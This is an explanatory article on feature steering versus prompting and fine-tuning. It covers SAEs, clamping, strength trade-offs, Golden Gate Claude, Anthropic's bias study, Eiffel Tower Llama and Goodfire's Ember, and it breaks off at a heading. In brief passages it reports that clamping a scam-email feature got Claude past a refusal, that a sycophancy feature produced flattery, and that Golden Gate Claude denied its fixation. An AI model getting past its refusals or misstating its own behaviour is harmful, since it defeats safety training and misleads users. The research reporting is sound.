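# Feature steering versus prompting as a practical way to control language models

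## How prompting, fine-tuning and steering change a model's output

Feature steering controls a language model by changing its internal state as it generates text, without changing its instructions or its weights, the numbers learned in training. A developer finds a pattern in the model's internal state that is associated with a concept, such as politeness or the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthens or weakens it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced the idea to a wide audience in May 2024 with Golden Gate Claude, and researchers and companies have since tried to turn it into a practical tool.

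Feature steering competes with two other ways of controlling a model. Prompting uses written instructions or examples in the model's input and takes almost no effort to try. Fine-tuning trains the model further, which changes its weights. Steering is therefore useful to a developer only if it does something better than a well-written instruction or a short training run would.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

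A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. It computes these probabilities by passing the text through a stack of layers, a few dozen in the smaller open models. At each layer, the model has a list of numbers for every token, usually thousands long, called the token's activation.

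Each layer reads the activation, computes something from it and adds the result to it. The running total is called the residual stream, and *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes it as a direct path from the first layer to the last. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, a change made halfway through the model tends to carry through to the end. After the last layer, the model rescales the activation to a standard size (normalisation) and converts it into one score for each token in its vocabulary.

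### What each method alters

Prompting changes the model's input. Jørgensen and Hansen give the example of a developer who wants a model to write about baseball, and who puts a passage before the request for a poem telling the model to work baseball into everything. For their prompting baseline, they have a second language model write that passage, as Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) did in *AxBench*, the benchmark on which prompting beat steering. A prompt also works by changing the model's activations. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, express its effect as a quantity that the model computes and adds to the activations of each token in the reply.

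To fine-tune a model, a developer collects examples of the replies they want and adjusts the model's weights to make such replies more probable. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves them unchanged and trains a small add-on, which needs much less computing power. Heyman and Vandeputte argue that fine-tuning takes a lot of computing power, typically needs a lot of human-annotated data and can accidentally undo a model's safety training. The need for human-annotated data is now less of an obstacle for narrow jobs. Wu and colleagues had a language model write their training examples for less than a hundredth of a cent each, and fine-tuned on 72 of them per concept.

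Activation steering changes a model's activations while it generates text, without changing the prompt or the weights. Most methods add a steering vector to the residual stream. This vector is a list of numbers, the same length as the activation, that points in the direction of some behaviour. Removing it restores the original model. The hard parts are finding a good direction and deciding how strongly to steer.

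### A direction from examples

The simplest recipe is the difference in means. The developer gathers one set of texts that show the behaviour and another set that lack it, runs both through the model, and records the activations at a chosen layer. The steering vector v is the average of the first set minus the average of the second:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

Whatever the two sets have in common cancels out. If polite replies average (3, 1, 2) and rude ones average (1, 1, 2), the vector is (2, 0, 0), and only the first number has anything to do with politeness. The model then runs on new prompts with a multiple of v added to each activation h:

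h → h + αv

The number α is the steering strength. Steering has no effect when α is zero, and a negative value pushes the model away from the behaviour. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) built their vectors from 500 positive and 500 negative generated texts. They told a model to display a trait for the positive texts, and for the negative ones they either asked for the opposite trait or let the model write from an empty prompt. They then added the same vector at every position of the input, though some researchers steer only the last token.

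The vector captures every difference between the two sets, including unintended ones, so if the polite examples are also longer, the vector will partly encode length as well as politeness. The developer also has to know in advance which behaviour to look for.

### A direction from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Each entry is a feature, and many features match a concept that a person can name, though nobody picks the concepts beforehand. Strictly speaking, feature steering is activation steering that raises or lowers one of these features.

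The network has two halves. The encoder computes how strongly each feature i is present in an activation x, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from those values:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some degree. Training sets the encoder's weights wᵢ and offsets bᵢ, the constant c, and each feature's direction dᵢ. It minimises the gap between x and its reconstruction x̂, plus a penalty on the feature values that keeps most of them at zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 of these were on per token, and about 65% never came on in a sample of ten million tokens.

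The features come out of training without names. To label one, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly, or have a language model do this when there are many features. The labels can be poor. Those that Wu and colleagues took from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, tended to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts, which they think partly explains why SAEs did badly in their tests. Even an accurate label describes only what a feature responds to, while steering depends on what it causes. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature could in principle respond reliably to something and have no function, so the only real check is to change it and see what the model writes.

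Clamping changes a model's output by fixing a feature's value at a chosen number regardless of the input. Jørgensen and Hansen first compute the reconstruction error, x − x̂, which is the part of the activation that the sparse autoencoder (SAE) did not capture. They then replace the feature's value and run the decoder again. Finally, they add the error back and pass the result to the next layer.

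In a simplified example, an activation has just three numbers, x = (2, 1, 0), and a feature has direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and value 0.5. The SAE, using this feature and some others, reconstructs the activation as (1.7, 1.1, 0), which leaves an error of (0.3, −0.1, 0). Clamping the feature to 4 raises its value by 3.5, which adds 3.5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.1, 2.8, 0) to the reconstruction, making it (3.8, 3.9, 0). Adding the error back gives the steered activation, (4.1, 3.8, 0).

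Adding (2.1, 2.8, 0) directly to the original activation gives the same answer, because the reconstruction cancels out. Clamping is therefore h + αv, with α depending on the feature's current value at each token. If the feature is already at 3, α is 1, and if the feature is off, α is 4. Adding back the error matters more in a real model than in this toy example. The Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% may be unexplained, and every steered token would lose that part without the correction.

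Templeton and colleagues measured clamping values in multiples of the highest activation a feature reached over the SAE's training data. They mostly used multiples between −10 and 10, and usually had to clamp a feature outside its natural range to get an interesting effect. They suspect this is because related features normally activate together, while they were clamping only one.

Templeton and colleagues also compared SAE features with difference-in-means vectors on seven concepts. They built the vectors from one or two examples and tuned the strength by hand. The vectors worked about as well as the features for two concepts and failed to steer usefully for the other five, including secrecy and sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user). This is weak evidence for SAEs because the team chose the seven concepts because feature steering worked on them, and anyone with a real application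 would use more than a couple of examples. The team acknowledges this, and expects features to be useful mainly for finding concepts that a developer would not have thought to specify.

### Why too much strength ruins the text

Every steering method has a point beyond which the model writes nonsense. Templeton and colleagues found that clamping a feature to about 100 times its maximum typically made Claude 3 Sonnet repeat a single token indefinitely. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) gives a milder example, in which the prompt asks what machine learning is and the steering vector pushes the model towards emoji. The model writes a plain definition if the push is too weak, a definition with emoji if it is suitable, and only a row of emoji if it is too strong.

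Normalisation explains the extreme case. Suppose a different prompt produces the activation (0, 1, 2) instead of the earlier (2, 1, 0). Adding 100 times the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) to each gives (62, 81, 0) for the earlier activation and (60, 81, 2) for the new one. Normalisation roughly rescales these to length one, giving (0.61, 0.79, 0) and (0.60, 0.80, 0.02), which are almost the same. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove the general result for transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models: as α grows, the scores for the next token approach values that depend only on the steering vector. A model that computes the same scores at every step will keep producing the same few tokens.

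The usable range of steering strengths is well below that limit. In a simplified model, the same researchers show that as strength increases, most tokens become more likely up to a peak and then less likely, and that tokens unrelated to the target concept peak earlier than related ones. So at some strengths, the concept should appear in the output while the model still has a reasonable choice of words. The peaks occur at different strengths for different prompts, so a setting that suits one prompt may be too strong for the next.

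Even gentle steering makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. In theory, cross-entropy, the usual measure of this error, rises with the square of the steering strength α when α is near zero, so halving a small α cuts the damage to about a quarter. The proof rests on some unrealistic assumptions, such as that each concept is a separate set of tokens, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured the predicted U-shaped curve on a million tokens of web text in real models of many sizes.

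Newer experiments show the same trade-off between steering strength and coherence. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that as uniform steering of the open model Qwen3.6-27B got stronger, cross-entropy rose and the text became less coherent. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) describes 224 combinations of steering vector and strength for moving a story between calm and storm, with strengths from 5% to 50% of the typical size of the residual stream. Strong steering in the middle layers changed the weather most effectively, but strong steering also reduced coherence the most.

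### What a fair comparison has to measure

A score for the target behaviour alone is nearly useless, because a row of emoji would get a perfect score on a test that only checks for emoji. A coherence score alone is no better, because a steering strength of zero keeps the text fluent without changing the behaviour. A fair test has to measure both, along with how much accuracy the model loses on ordinary tasks such as mathematics or factual questions.

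Standard benchmarks can miss a loss of coherence. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that amplifying a personality trait consistently made text less coherent, and that losses on tests of knowledge and fluency did not predict how much. Coherence also broke down sooner and more steeply when steering towards an extreme persona than towards neutral behaviour.

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough attempt so far to measure steering's wanted effect and side effects together, using 23 methods and 15 metrics. They found that both generally grow as strength increases. It therefore makes sense to compare methods across the full range of strengths, or at the same level of damage. Taimeskhanov and colleagues similarly suggest setting a limit on the loss of quality, then choosing the strength α that brings out the concept most within that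 limit. Choosing the best strength on the same prompts used for the final score gives steering a small unfair advantage, because a fixed prompt has no strength setting to tune.

### What an LLM judge can get wrong

Researchers usually rely on an LLM judge, a language model that rates other models' outputs, instead of human raters. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists the known biases of such judges: they give higher scores to whichever answer comes first, to longer answers, and to answers from their own model family. They are also less reliable in languages with little training data. The family bias is a particular concern for steering research. *MetaSteer* (2026) notes that studies typically use a single judge, and that the training or evaluation data sometimes comes from the same model family as the judge.

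A judge can also give misleading scores by correctly following a bad instruction. In the experiments of *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026), the judge had to rate the presence of a behaviour from 0 to 10 and ignore factual correctness. This is reasonable if only the behaviour matters, but a reply that gets every fact wrong can still score 10.

How reliable a model judge is depends on the question it is asked. In 7,200 comparisons reported in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), judges from different families chose the steered answer, the baseline or a tie, and agreed 59.2% of the time. Rewording the judge's instruction moved the preference for one method from 40% of items to 66%. Agreement is much higher on coarser tasks. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), a judge sorted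 outputs into normal, on-concept and corrupted, and matched the single human annotator 94% of the time. Labels for weak, successful and excessive steering in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* also agreed well with human labels on 600 outputs. Judges can evidently tell a broken answer from a sound one, but a narrow win for one method over another deserves much less trust when it comes from one judge with one wording.

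### Who can use each method

Anyone who can send text to a model can prompt it. Fine-tuning requires either the model's weights or a provider willing to run the training for its customers. Steering requires the ability to change the model's activations while it runs. Companies that host models seldom offer this, so most people outside the large laboratories can steer only models whose weights they can download. Wu and colleagues needed access to the model's internals for their evaluation, so they used Google's open Gemma 2 models.

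Feature steering is possible on fewer models still, because it requires an SAE for the particular model and layer. Wu and colleagues chose Gemma 2 partly because SAEs already existed for it. Training new SAEs for the largest models takes a lot of computation. Templeton and colleagues estimated that finding all the features of Claude 3 Sonnet with their methods would take much more computation than training the model had. A difference-in-means vector, by contrast, requires only example texts and a way to record activations.

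### The advantages that supporters claim

One claimed advantage of steering is that its strength, α, can take any value. Yang and colleagues note that prompting, by contrast, has no explicit mechanism for adjusting a behaviour by degrees. A writer can ask for "slightly" or "very" formal prose, but nothing guarantees that the model will treat those words as evenly spaced degrees of formality. Steering also uses no prompt tokens, whereas a long instruction takes up room in the input and the model has to process it.

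Another claim is that steering is harder to override than prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte observe that prompts are open to injection attacks, in which hostile text in the input displaces the developer's instructions, and that part of steering's appeal is that it may be more robust to attack. A user cannot tell the model to disregard a steering vector as they can a sentence in the prompt. They may still be able to counteract the vector by other means, and experiments are needed to find out whether they can.

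Finally, Wu and colleagues claim that methods that work on a model's representations have an interpretability advantage over prompting. A developer who turns up a feature labelled "formal language" has at least a hypothesis about what changed inside the model, which is more than a prompt offers, but the hypothesis is only as good as the label. Similarly, being able to adjust steering strength continuously is much less useful if the range of strengths that works is narrow and changes from one prompt to the next.

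## Golden Gate Claude and Anthropic's later trials

Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity* on 21 May 2024 and put Golden Gate Claude online two days later. Templeton and colleagues wanted to learn whether sparse autoencoders would work on a large commercial model, because earlier researchers had trained them on much smaller ones. They used steering to check their interpretations of the features.

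### Finding and clamping the bridge feature

The bridge feature came from the largest of the three SAEs, which had too many features for anyone to read through. The team mostly searched by entering a short phrase about a concept and listing the features that activated most strongly at a particular word. At the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top feature responded to the landmark itself. The next four responded, respectively, to the word "bridge" in several languages, to words in phrases involving "Golden Gate", to the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and to famous landmarks such as Machu Picchu. A developer who wants to steer towards a concept therefore has to choose among several plausible features. A larger SAE makes this choice harder. The smallest of the three had one San Francisco feature, while the largest had eleven narrower ones.

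The team then tested how closely the top feature tracked the bridge. They had Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, rate about 1,000 places where the feature was active, from 0 (nothing to do with the bridge) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations consistently matched. Weak ones also occurred for other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. The feature also activated on photographs of the bridge, although the team had trained the SAE only on text, and on the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Japanese, Russian and Greek. The team had no rigorous way to measure how reliably the feature activates when the bridge is the subject.

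Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its maximum activation at every token in both the user's message and the reply. The model then described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Clamping a feature for transport infrastructure to 5 times its maximum made the model mention a bridge when it otherwise would not have.

The most informative test in the paper used a feature that activates on bugs in code. When the team clamped this feature to 3 times its maximum activation, the model wrote an error message for a correct function that adds two numbers. At −5 times the maximum, the model was given a function with a misspelled variable name and wrote the result that working code would have produced. The team also clamped a feature that activates on functions that add numbers to 5 times its maximum. When asked about a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered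 3 and explained that the function returns the sum.

Some of the tests changed the model's behavior. A feature for sycophantic praise, set to 5 times its maximum, made the model call a user an unmatched genius for claiming to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". A feature for scam emails, set to 10 times its maximum, made it write a request for $1,000,000 that it normally refused to write. The team reported strengths from 2 to 20 times a feature's maximum, so someone had to find a suitable value for each feature by trial and error.

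### What users saw

Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude* (23 May 2024), invited anyone to try the steered model by clicking a bridge logo on the Claude website. It did not mention the steering strength, so the best available guide is the paper's setting of 10 times the maximum. When users asked how to spend $10, the model would suggest driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and its love story would be about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

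In *Golden Gate Claude*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) describes asking the model for names for a pet pelican. Its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", which is a reasonable answer. He also asked for a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels, and the result was unusable. The ingredients included a box of Golden Gate Bridge baked bricks and a gallon of seawater, and one step called for a hot air balloon or helicopter.

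The GitHub user riceissa (2024), in *golden gate claude, round 1*, tried to persuade the model to stop bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. The model denied that it was fixated on the bridge or kept mentioning it. The user then proposed a game in which the model had to avoid mentioning San Francisco or the bridge for ten replies. It agreed but lost within a few turns, and it lost every new round as well. In the last round, when asked where it was, it described the bridge rising "majestically into the air".

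This is some evidence that steering is harder to override than a prompt, because the user's instructions failed to cancel the vector. That persistence is also a drawback, since the clamp acted on every token regardless of what the user wanted, and a developer steering a real product would usually want a user's reasonable request to have some effect. The model's denials are another problem. A prompted model can in principle report its instruction because the text is in its context, whereas nothing in Golden Gate Claude's conversation explained why the bridge kept coming up.

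Anthropic had promised access to Golden Gate Claude only "for a short time", and later added a note that the model had been online for 24 hours as a research demo. It gave no other reason for ending access. The company had not offered the model as a working assistant, and it warned users on the page not to expect "reasonable" responses.

### Cause and usefulness

The experiments are good evidence that the bridge feature causes the model to talk about the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had interpreted the feature only from texts and images that activated it. When they increased its value in conversations where it was inactive, the model talked about the bridge, as they had predicted. A large push in an arbitrary direction might have damaged the replies, but would have been very unlikely to make them about one particular bridge. The evidence is weaker on what the feature does in ordinary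 use, since the team set it to 10 times the highest value they saw in the SAE's training data.

None of this shows that steering is useful. Templeton and colleagues write that their goal was to establish the features' causal effects, not to improve steering, and they published no measure of how helpful the steered replies were. A one-line instruction to mention the bridge in every reply would have produced much the same behavior, and any recipes would probably still have been usable.

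In its announcement, Anthropic contrasted the method with prompting and fine-tuning, and called it "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations. The change was precise in that it altered one feature and left the rest of the reconstruction alone. This did not establish that the change in behaviour was equally precise, and Anthropic did not publish measurements of that until October.

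### The beta steering interface

Anthropic also let selected outside developers steer Claude through the Beta Steering API, an interface that let their own programs send requests to the model. The Decoder's report *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek at the future* linked the interface to recent interpretability research, which suggests that it appeared within months of the May paper.

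Anthropic warned on the sign-up form that it could not admit everyone who applied. Those it accepted would be able to steer a subset of Claude's features, and would receive documentation, example code and, if there was enough demand, a Slack channel shared with Anthropic's team. In return, the company asked them to share what they built and comment on the design of the interface.

Testers agreed not to use the interface commercially, in production systems, or in customer-facing apps. Anthropic could monitor their use, withdraw their access for any reason, and change or discontinue the service at any time. Testers also agreed not to use steering to cause harm or to bypass Claude's ethical training. This last condition addressed a known risk, since the scam email experiment had already shown that clamping a single feature could get past a refusal. Offering only a subset of features would have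 allowed Anthropic to hold back the most dangerous ones.

It is unclear what became of the interface. Testers were banned from using it in production, so the trial could not have shown whether steering worked in a product, however enthusiastic they were. Goodfire, a start-up, later tried to sell feature steering, and Anthropic went on to use steering when testing its own models.

### The October 2024 study of social bias

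Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering*, published on 25 October 2024, was a more demanding test of the same SAE features. It tested whether steering could reduce social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet without making the model worse at other things. The researchers chose 29 features from the 34-million-feature SAE. Most concerned age, gender, discrimination, disability, political ideology or neutrality, but others concerned agreement, refusal, American history and Asian food.

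For each feature, the researchers tried nine strengths between −20 and 20, a range they describe as arbitrary. They measured capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and PubMedQA, which tests biomedical knowledge. They measured bias with BBQ, a question-answering benchmark that covers nine kinds of social bias, and with opinion questions that a language model wrote about abortion and immigration. They calculated scores from ten sampled answers to each question, which made the results somewhat noisy even without steering.

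MMLU accuracy held up reasonably well at steering strengths between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range. The same range worked for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers, and the PubMedQA results were similar. A developer could therefore start from a known safe range instead of searching for one for each feature. However, multiple-choice benchmarks can miss a loss of coherence.

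*Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) illustrates the decline with a feature for awareness of gender bias. The prompt was to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, the model gave several completions, some with "he" and some with "she". At a steering strength of 5, it gave one completion with "she" and added that nursing has historically been a female-dominated profession. At 12, it did not complete the sentence and instead produced rambling text about men in elementary school teaching.

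Templeton and colleagues had published almost the same reply, produced by setting the same feature to 5 times its maximum, so the two scales are probably the same. If so, the paper's bridge experiment, at 10, used twice the strength that the October study found safe. The pretzel recipe is roughly what one would expect at that strength.

### Effects on target and off target

Within the range from −5 to 5, some features had the effects their labels suggest. Anthropic highlights two that reduced bias on all nine BBQ dimensions, one labelled neutrality and impartiality and the other multiple perspectives and balance. Raising the multiple perspectives feature from 0 to 5 cut the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, but the overall bias score by only about 3%. This did not reduce accuracy on BBQ, whereas the neutrality feature reduced it slightly.

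Other features had effects that a developer would not want. Raising the gender bias awareness feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10%, so a developer who turned it up hoping for a more careful model would have made the problem worse. Anthropic suggests that the model may have overemphasised gender in its answers, and notes that a feature's label does not necessarily show which way the feature will push them. The same change also raised the age bias score by 13%, even though the feature does not necessarily activate on texts about age.

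The opinion questions produced larger changes. Raising a feature labelled "pro-life, anti-abortion" from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 points, and raising a feature for left-wing ideologies reduced it by 47 points. Anthropic gives these changes as percentages but seems to mean percentage points, since it describes a fall from 25% to nearly zero as a decrease of 25%. A political neutrality feature moved the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, an even split.

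Steering with the left-wing feature cut the share of anti-immigration answers from 25% to nearly zero, while the pro-life feature raised it by 21.6 points. The share changed by only 3.9 points with a feature for the idea that immigrants take jobs from native workers, even though that feature seems the obvious choice for steering this topic. The labels of these last two features were therefore poor guides to their effects on immigration answers. Anthropic suspects that the concepts are correlated inside the model. Views on abortion and immigration often go together in written text, so a model could easily learn to link them.

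The researchers did not compare features with difference-in-means vectors, but they did run a small comparison with prompts. They wrote five instructions on each topic, from strong support to strong opposition, and recorded the answers on both topics. Durmus gives these results:

| Position in the prompt | Abortion prompt: anti-abortion answers | Abortion prompt: anti-immigration answers | Immigration prompt: anti-immigration answers | Immigration prompt: anti-abortion answers |
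|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly in favour | 13.05% | 40.85% | 6.4% | 38.7% |
| Generally in favour | 12.8% | 16.3% | 4.3% | 29.6% |
| Mixed or balanced | 46.5% | 34.2% | 24.2% | 50.65% |
| Generally against or cautious | 83.0% | 51.45% | 51.9% | 51.85% |
| Strongly against | 68.05% | 48.45% | 55.2% | 51.0% |

The abortion prompts moved anti-abortion answers across a range of about 70 points, compared with 50 for the pro-life feature. They also moved anti-immigration answers across about 35 points, compared with 21.6 for the feature. The unintended effect was thus about half the size of the intended one for the prompts and slightly under half for the feature. Prompting was more powerful but no more selective, and Anthropic calls the two methods comparable. On immigration, prompts moved answers across about 51 points, compared with 3.9 for the feature with the matching label.

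The table also gives some support for a numerical control, because stronger wording in a prompt does not reliably produce a stronger effect. Telling the model to oppose abortion in all circumstances produced fewer anti-abortion answers than telling it to oppose abortion in general. But the comparison used only five prompts per topic and included no capability scores for the prompted model, so it cannot settle which method is better.

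Anthropic concluded that feature steering "may not yet be a reliable way" to make targeted changes. It had tested 29 features out of millions, only on multiple-choice questions, and had steered the user's question as well as the reply, which may have distorted how the model read the question. The researchers proposed several refinements:

- steering only the tokens of the reply
- multiplying features that are already on, instead of adding a constant that may push the model into a state it never normally enters
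- removing a feature's direction from the activations altogether
- changing one feature only when another is on
- training a larger SAE, whose features might have fewer side effects

### Eiffel Tower Llama

Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private, so outsiders could not repeat these experiments on the same model. "The Eiffel Tower Llama" later attempted the nearest open equivalent, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, and existing SAEs for seven of its 32 layers. Because Anthropic had chosen a middle layer, the project searched layer 15 on Neuronpedia. It found only one feature that clearly responded to the Eiffel Tower, with a highest recorded activation of 4.77.

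The first difficulty was choosing the steering strength. Anthropic's range of 5 to 10 times the maximum corresponded to values of about 24 to 48, but on Llama anything above 20 almost always produced gibberish. The effect of smaller values varied with the prompt. When the developers asked the model who it was, it claimed to be a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and repeated itself senselessly at 11. When they asked for business ideas, a strength of 8 had no obvious effect, and at 11 the model gave a sensible reply that mentioned the tower.

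The developers could not explain why Claude had tolerated much higher multiples. A multiple of a feature's maximum may be a poor unit for comparing models, because the damage depends on the size of the change relative to the rest of the activation. A feature with a small maximum can take a large multiple before it overwhelms the rest.

To choose a strength systematically, they borrowed the scoring method of AxBench. An LLM judge, in this case OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. They combined the three scores a, b and c with a harmonic mean:

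H = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

The harmonic mean counts as zero if any score is zero. An unsteered model that answers perfectly but never mentions the tower scores 0, 2 and 2. Its ordinary average is 1.33, which would beat many steered models, but its harmonic mean is zero. The developers also tracked three measures that were easier to compute: how improbable the text was under the unsteered model, how often three-word sequences repeated, and whether the word "Eiffel" appeared.

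They tried a range of strengths on 50 prompts. Weak steering changed almost nothing. As strength increased, the model began to mention the tower, and fluency and instruction following dropped abruptly at about the same point. At still higher strengths, the model stopped mentioning the tower and wrote only strings such as "E E E E". The best setting was about half the typical size of the layer's activations, or roughly twice the feature's maximum, and only a narrow range around it worked well.

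The developers then tested that setting on 400 prompts held out from tuning and compared it with an unsteered model given a short system prompt to refer to the Eiffel Tower in every reply. The steered model averaged 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency. The prompted model did better on every measure, including fluency, where it scored 1.55. Its harmonic mean was 1.67, compared with 0.44 for the steered model.

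The gap is wider than it appears from the steered model's separate scores. The harmonic mean of its three average scores would be about 1.0. The developers instead calculated a harmonic mean for each answer and then averaged the results, which gave 0.44 because many answers scored zero on at least one measure. Failed answers typically either left out the tower or mentioned it in broken text, and no single steering strength could avoid both problems across 400 different prompts.

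Clamping the feature instead of adding a constant made the model mention the tower more often without further loss of fluency. This is consistent with Anthropic's choice of clamping, although Wu and colleagues had found it less effective on Gemma models. The developers suspect that clamping counteracts other features that suppress the tower, since responses sometimes included a claim to be the Eiffel Tower followed by a retraction. They also reduced repetition and improved fluency by making word sampling less random and penalising tokens that had already appeared.

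Steering more features helped only slightly. The developers identified 19 Eiffel Tower features across the seven layers, kept eight from the middle layers and used an automated search to tune all eight strengths at once. Fluency and instruction following improved slightly, while the tower appeared slightly less often. The benefit may have been small because the features were largely redundant, or because the very noisy scores kept the search from finding the best combination. Steering still performed worse than the system prompt.

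The result comes from one concept on one small model, so it does not show that Golden Gate Claude would have done equally badly. Claude 3 Sonnet is probably much more capable than Llama 3.1 8B, and Anthropic could pick a striking example from millions of features. The prompted Llama was not ideal either, as its developers noticed that it tended to mention the tower perfunctorily. The two projects also had different standards of success. Golden Gate Claude only had to be recognisably obsessed with a bridge, and users enjoyed it more when the answers were absurd. Under the scoring used for Llama, Willison's pretzel recipe would presumably get full marks for the concept but zero for following the instruction, giving it a harmonic mean of zero.

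## Ember, Goodfire's commercial steering service

Anthropic had barred its testers from using steering in a product, but Goodfire, a start-up that studies the internal workings of AI models, set out to sell it for that purpose. In September 2024, Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced a research preview, a desktop interface where people could inspect and adjust the features of Meta's Llama 3 8B. On 23 December 2024, Goodfire launched Ember, a paid service that let developers' own programs do the same.

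### What Ember offered

Ember hosted two of Meta's open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, along with an SAE for each, so developers didn't need the hardware to run a large model or the means to train an SAE. It accepted requests in the same format as OpenAI's service, so developers could try it without rewriting much of their software.

Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, reports that Ember cost $0.35 per million tokens for the 8B model and $1.90 for the 70B. Each organisation could use at most 50,000 tokens a minute. If a typical exchange took 1,000 tokens, that would allow 50 exchanges a minute, plenty for a trial but tight for a popular app. In January 2025, Goodfire gave people with their own hardware another option by releasing the SAEs behind Ember for anyone to download, as its *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* explains.

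Goodfire called a steered model a variant. It consisted of the original model plus a list of feature changes, which the developer could save to a file and reload. Goodfire's *Quickstart* guide gives three ways to find features to change. A developer could search the feature labels by meaning, compare two sets of example conversations, or describe the desired behaviour and let Auto Steer choose the features. For the comparison, the developer supplied matched pairs of conversations, one showing the behaviour and one not. Ember found the features that distinguished them, then re-ranked those features using a written description of the goal.

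Ember also supported conditional rules. In the guide's example, one rule sets two joke features to 0.5 whenever features for talking like a pirate are active, so the model jokes only when it is talking like a pirate. Another rule stops the reply if the pirate features rise above 0.75. A developer who did not know which features to use as the trigger could describe the condition in words and have Ember pick the features.

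These rules dealt with an obvious weakness of Golden Gate Claude, and Anthropic had proposed the same refinement in October.

Before launching Ember, Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour. It also filtered what users sent and what the models wrote. Safety researchers could apply for access to the removed features.

### How Auto Steer chose its edits

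Choosing features by hand is slow, and Goodfire acknowledged that finding the right ones at the right strength was a challenge in a model as large as Llama 3.3 70B. Auto Steer was its answer. The developer typed a short request such as "be funny", and the tool did the rest. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, describe the procedure:

1. Auto Steer generates contrasting examples, some that show the behaviour and some that do not.
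2. It uses the SAE's dictionary to find features that separate the two groups.
3. It optimises a target value for each of those features.
4. It returns a short list of edits, each consisting of a feature's number and the value to give it.

Changing several features at once is still activation steering with a single vector. If the tool picks k features with directions d₁ to dₖ, and the edits change their values by α₁ to αₖ, the activation h becomes

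h → h + α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + αₖdₖ

Like a difference in means, Auto Steer starts from contrasting examples, but it can use only a few features from the dictionary. The developer can read their labels and delete one that looks wrong, which is impossible with a raw list of thousands of numbers. However, if the dictionary represents a behaviour badly, the edits will be bad too, and a feature that separates funny texts from serious ones may respond to talk about humour without making the model funnier.

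### The case Goodfire made to developers

On 20 November 2024, a month before Ember's launch, Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, made the case for steering in *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*. He presents it as an addition to prompting, for use when further rewording stops helping or starts breaking things that used to work. Ho argues that a prompt is an indirect attempt to activate certain features inside the model, so a developer might as well set them directly.

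He is more critical of fine-tuning. Assembling a dataset takes skill, time and money, the model often learns accidental patterns from it, and finding the examples responsible is very difficult. He calls steering "effectively zero data, no-code fine-tuning", but says a developer who wants to teach the model new facts should still fine-tune, because steering can only draw on what the model already contains. Auto Steer wrote its own examples, so the developer didn't have to collect any. But a language model can also write fine-tuning examples, as Wu and colleagues had one do at negligible cost, so Auto Steer saves less work than it seems to.

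Ho's main argument against prompting is that features can take any value, while prompts force "binary choices". He supports this with a chart of a model's average reply length when Goodfire steered it towards conciseness by different amounts. He overstates the contrast, because a prompt can ask for 50 words or for 200. Length alone is also a poor measure of conciseness, since a reply can get shorter by leaving out the answer.

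The same numerical control is supposed to help companies that serve many kinds of customer. Ho imagines ten customer segments that each want a different level of brevity and technical detail. The company would adjust a few feature values for each user, or give users sliders, instead of maintaining ten prompts. It would still have ten settings to test, and the sliders would have to work independently. Anthropic had reported a month earlier that a feature for one topic could shift a model's answers on another, so moving the brevity slider might well change the technical detail too.

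Ho also describes a customer service agent that offers bigger discounts when the model detects that the customer is angry. A prompt could contain the same instruction, but it would work only if the model detected the anger and followed the instruction. With a conditional rule, the developer sets the threshold and the software applies the rule every time.

### Early customers

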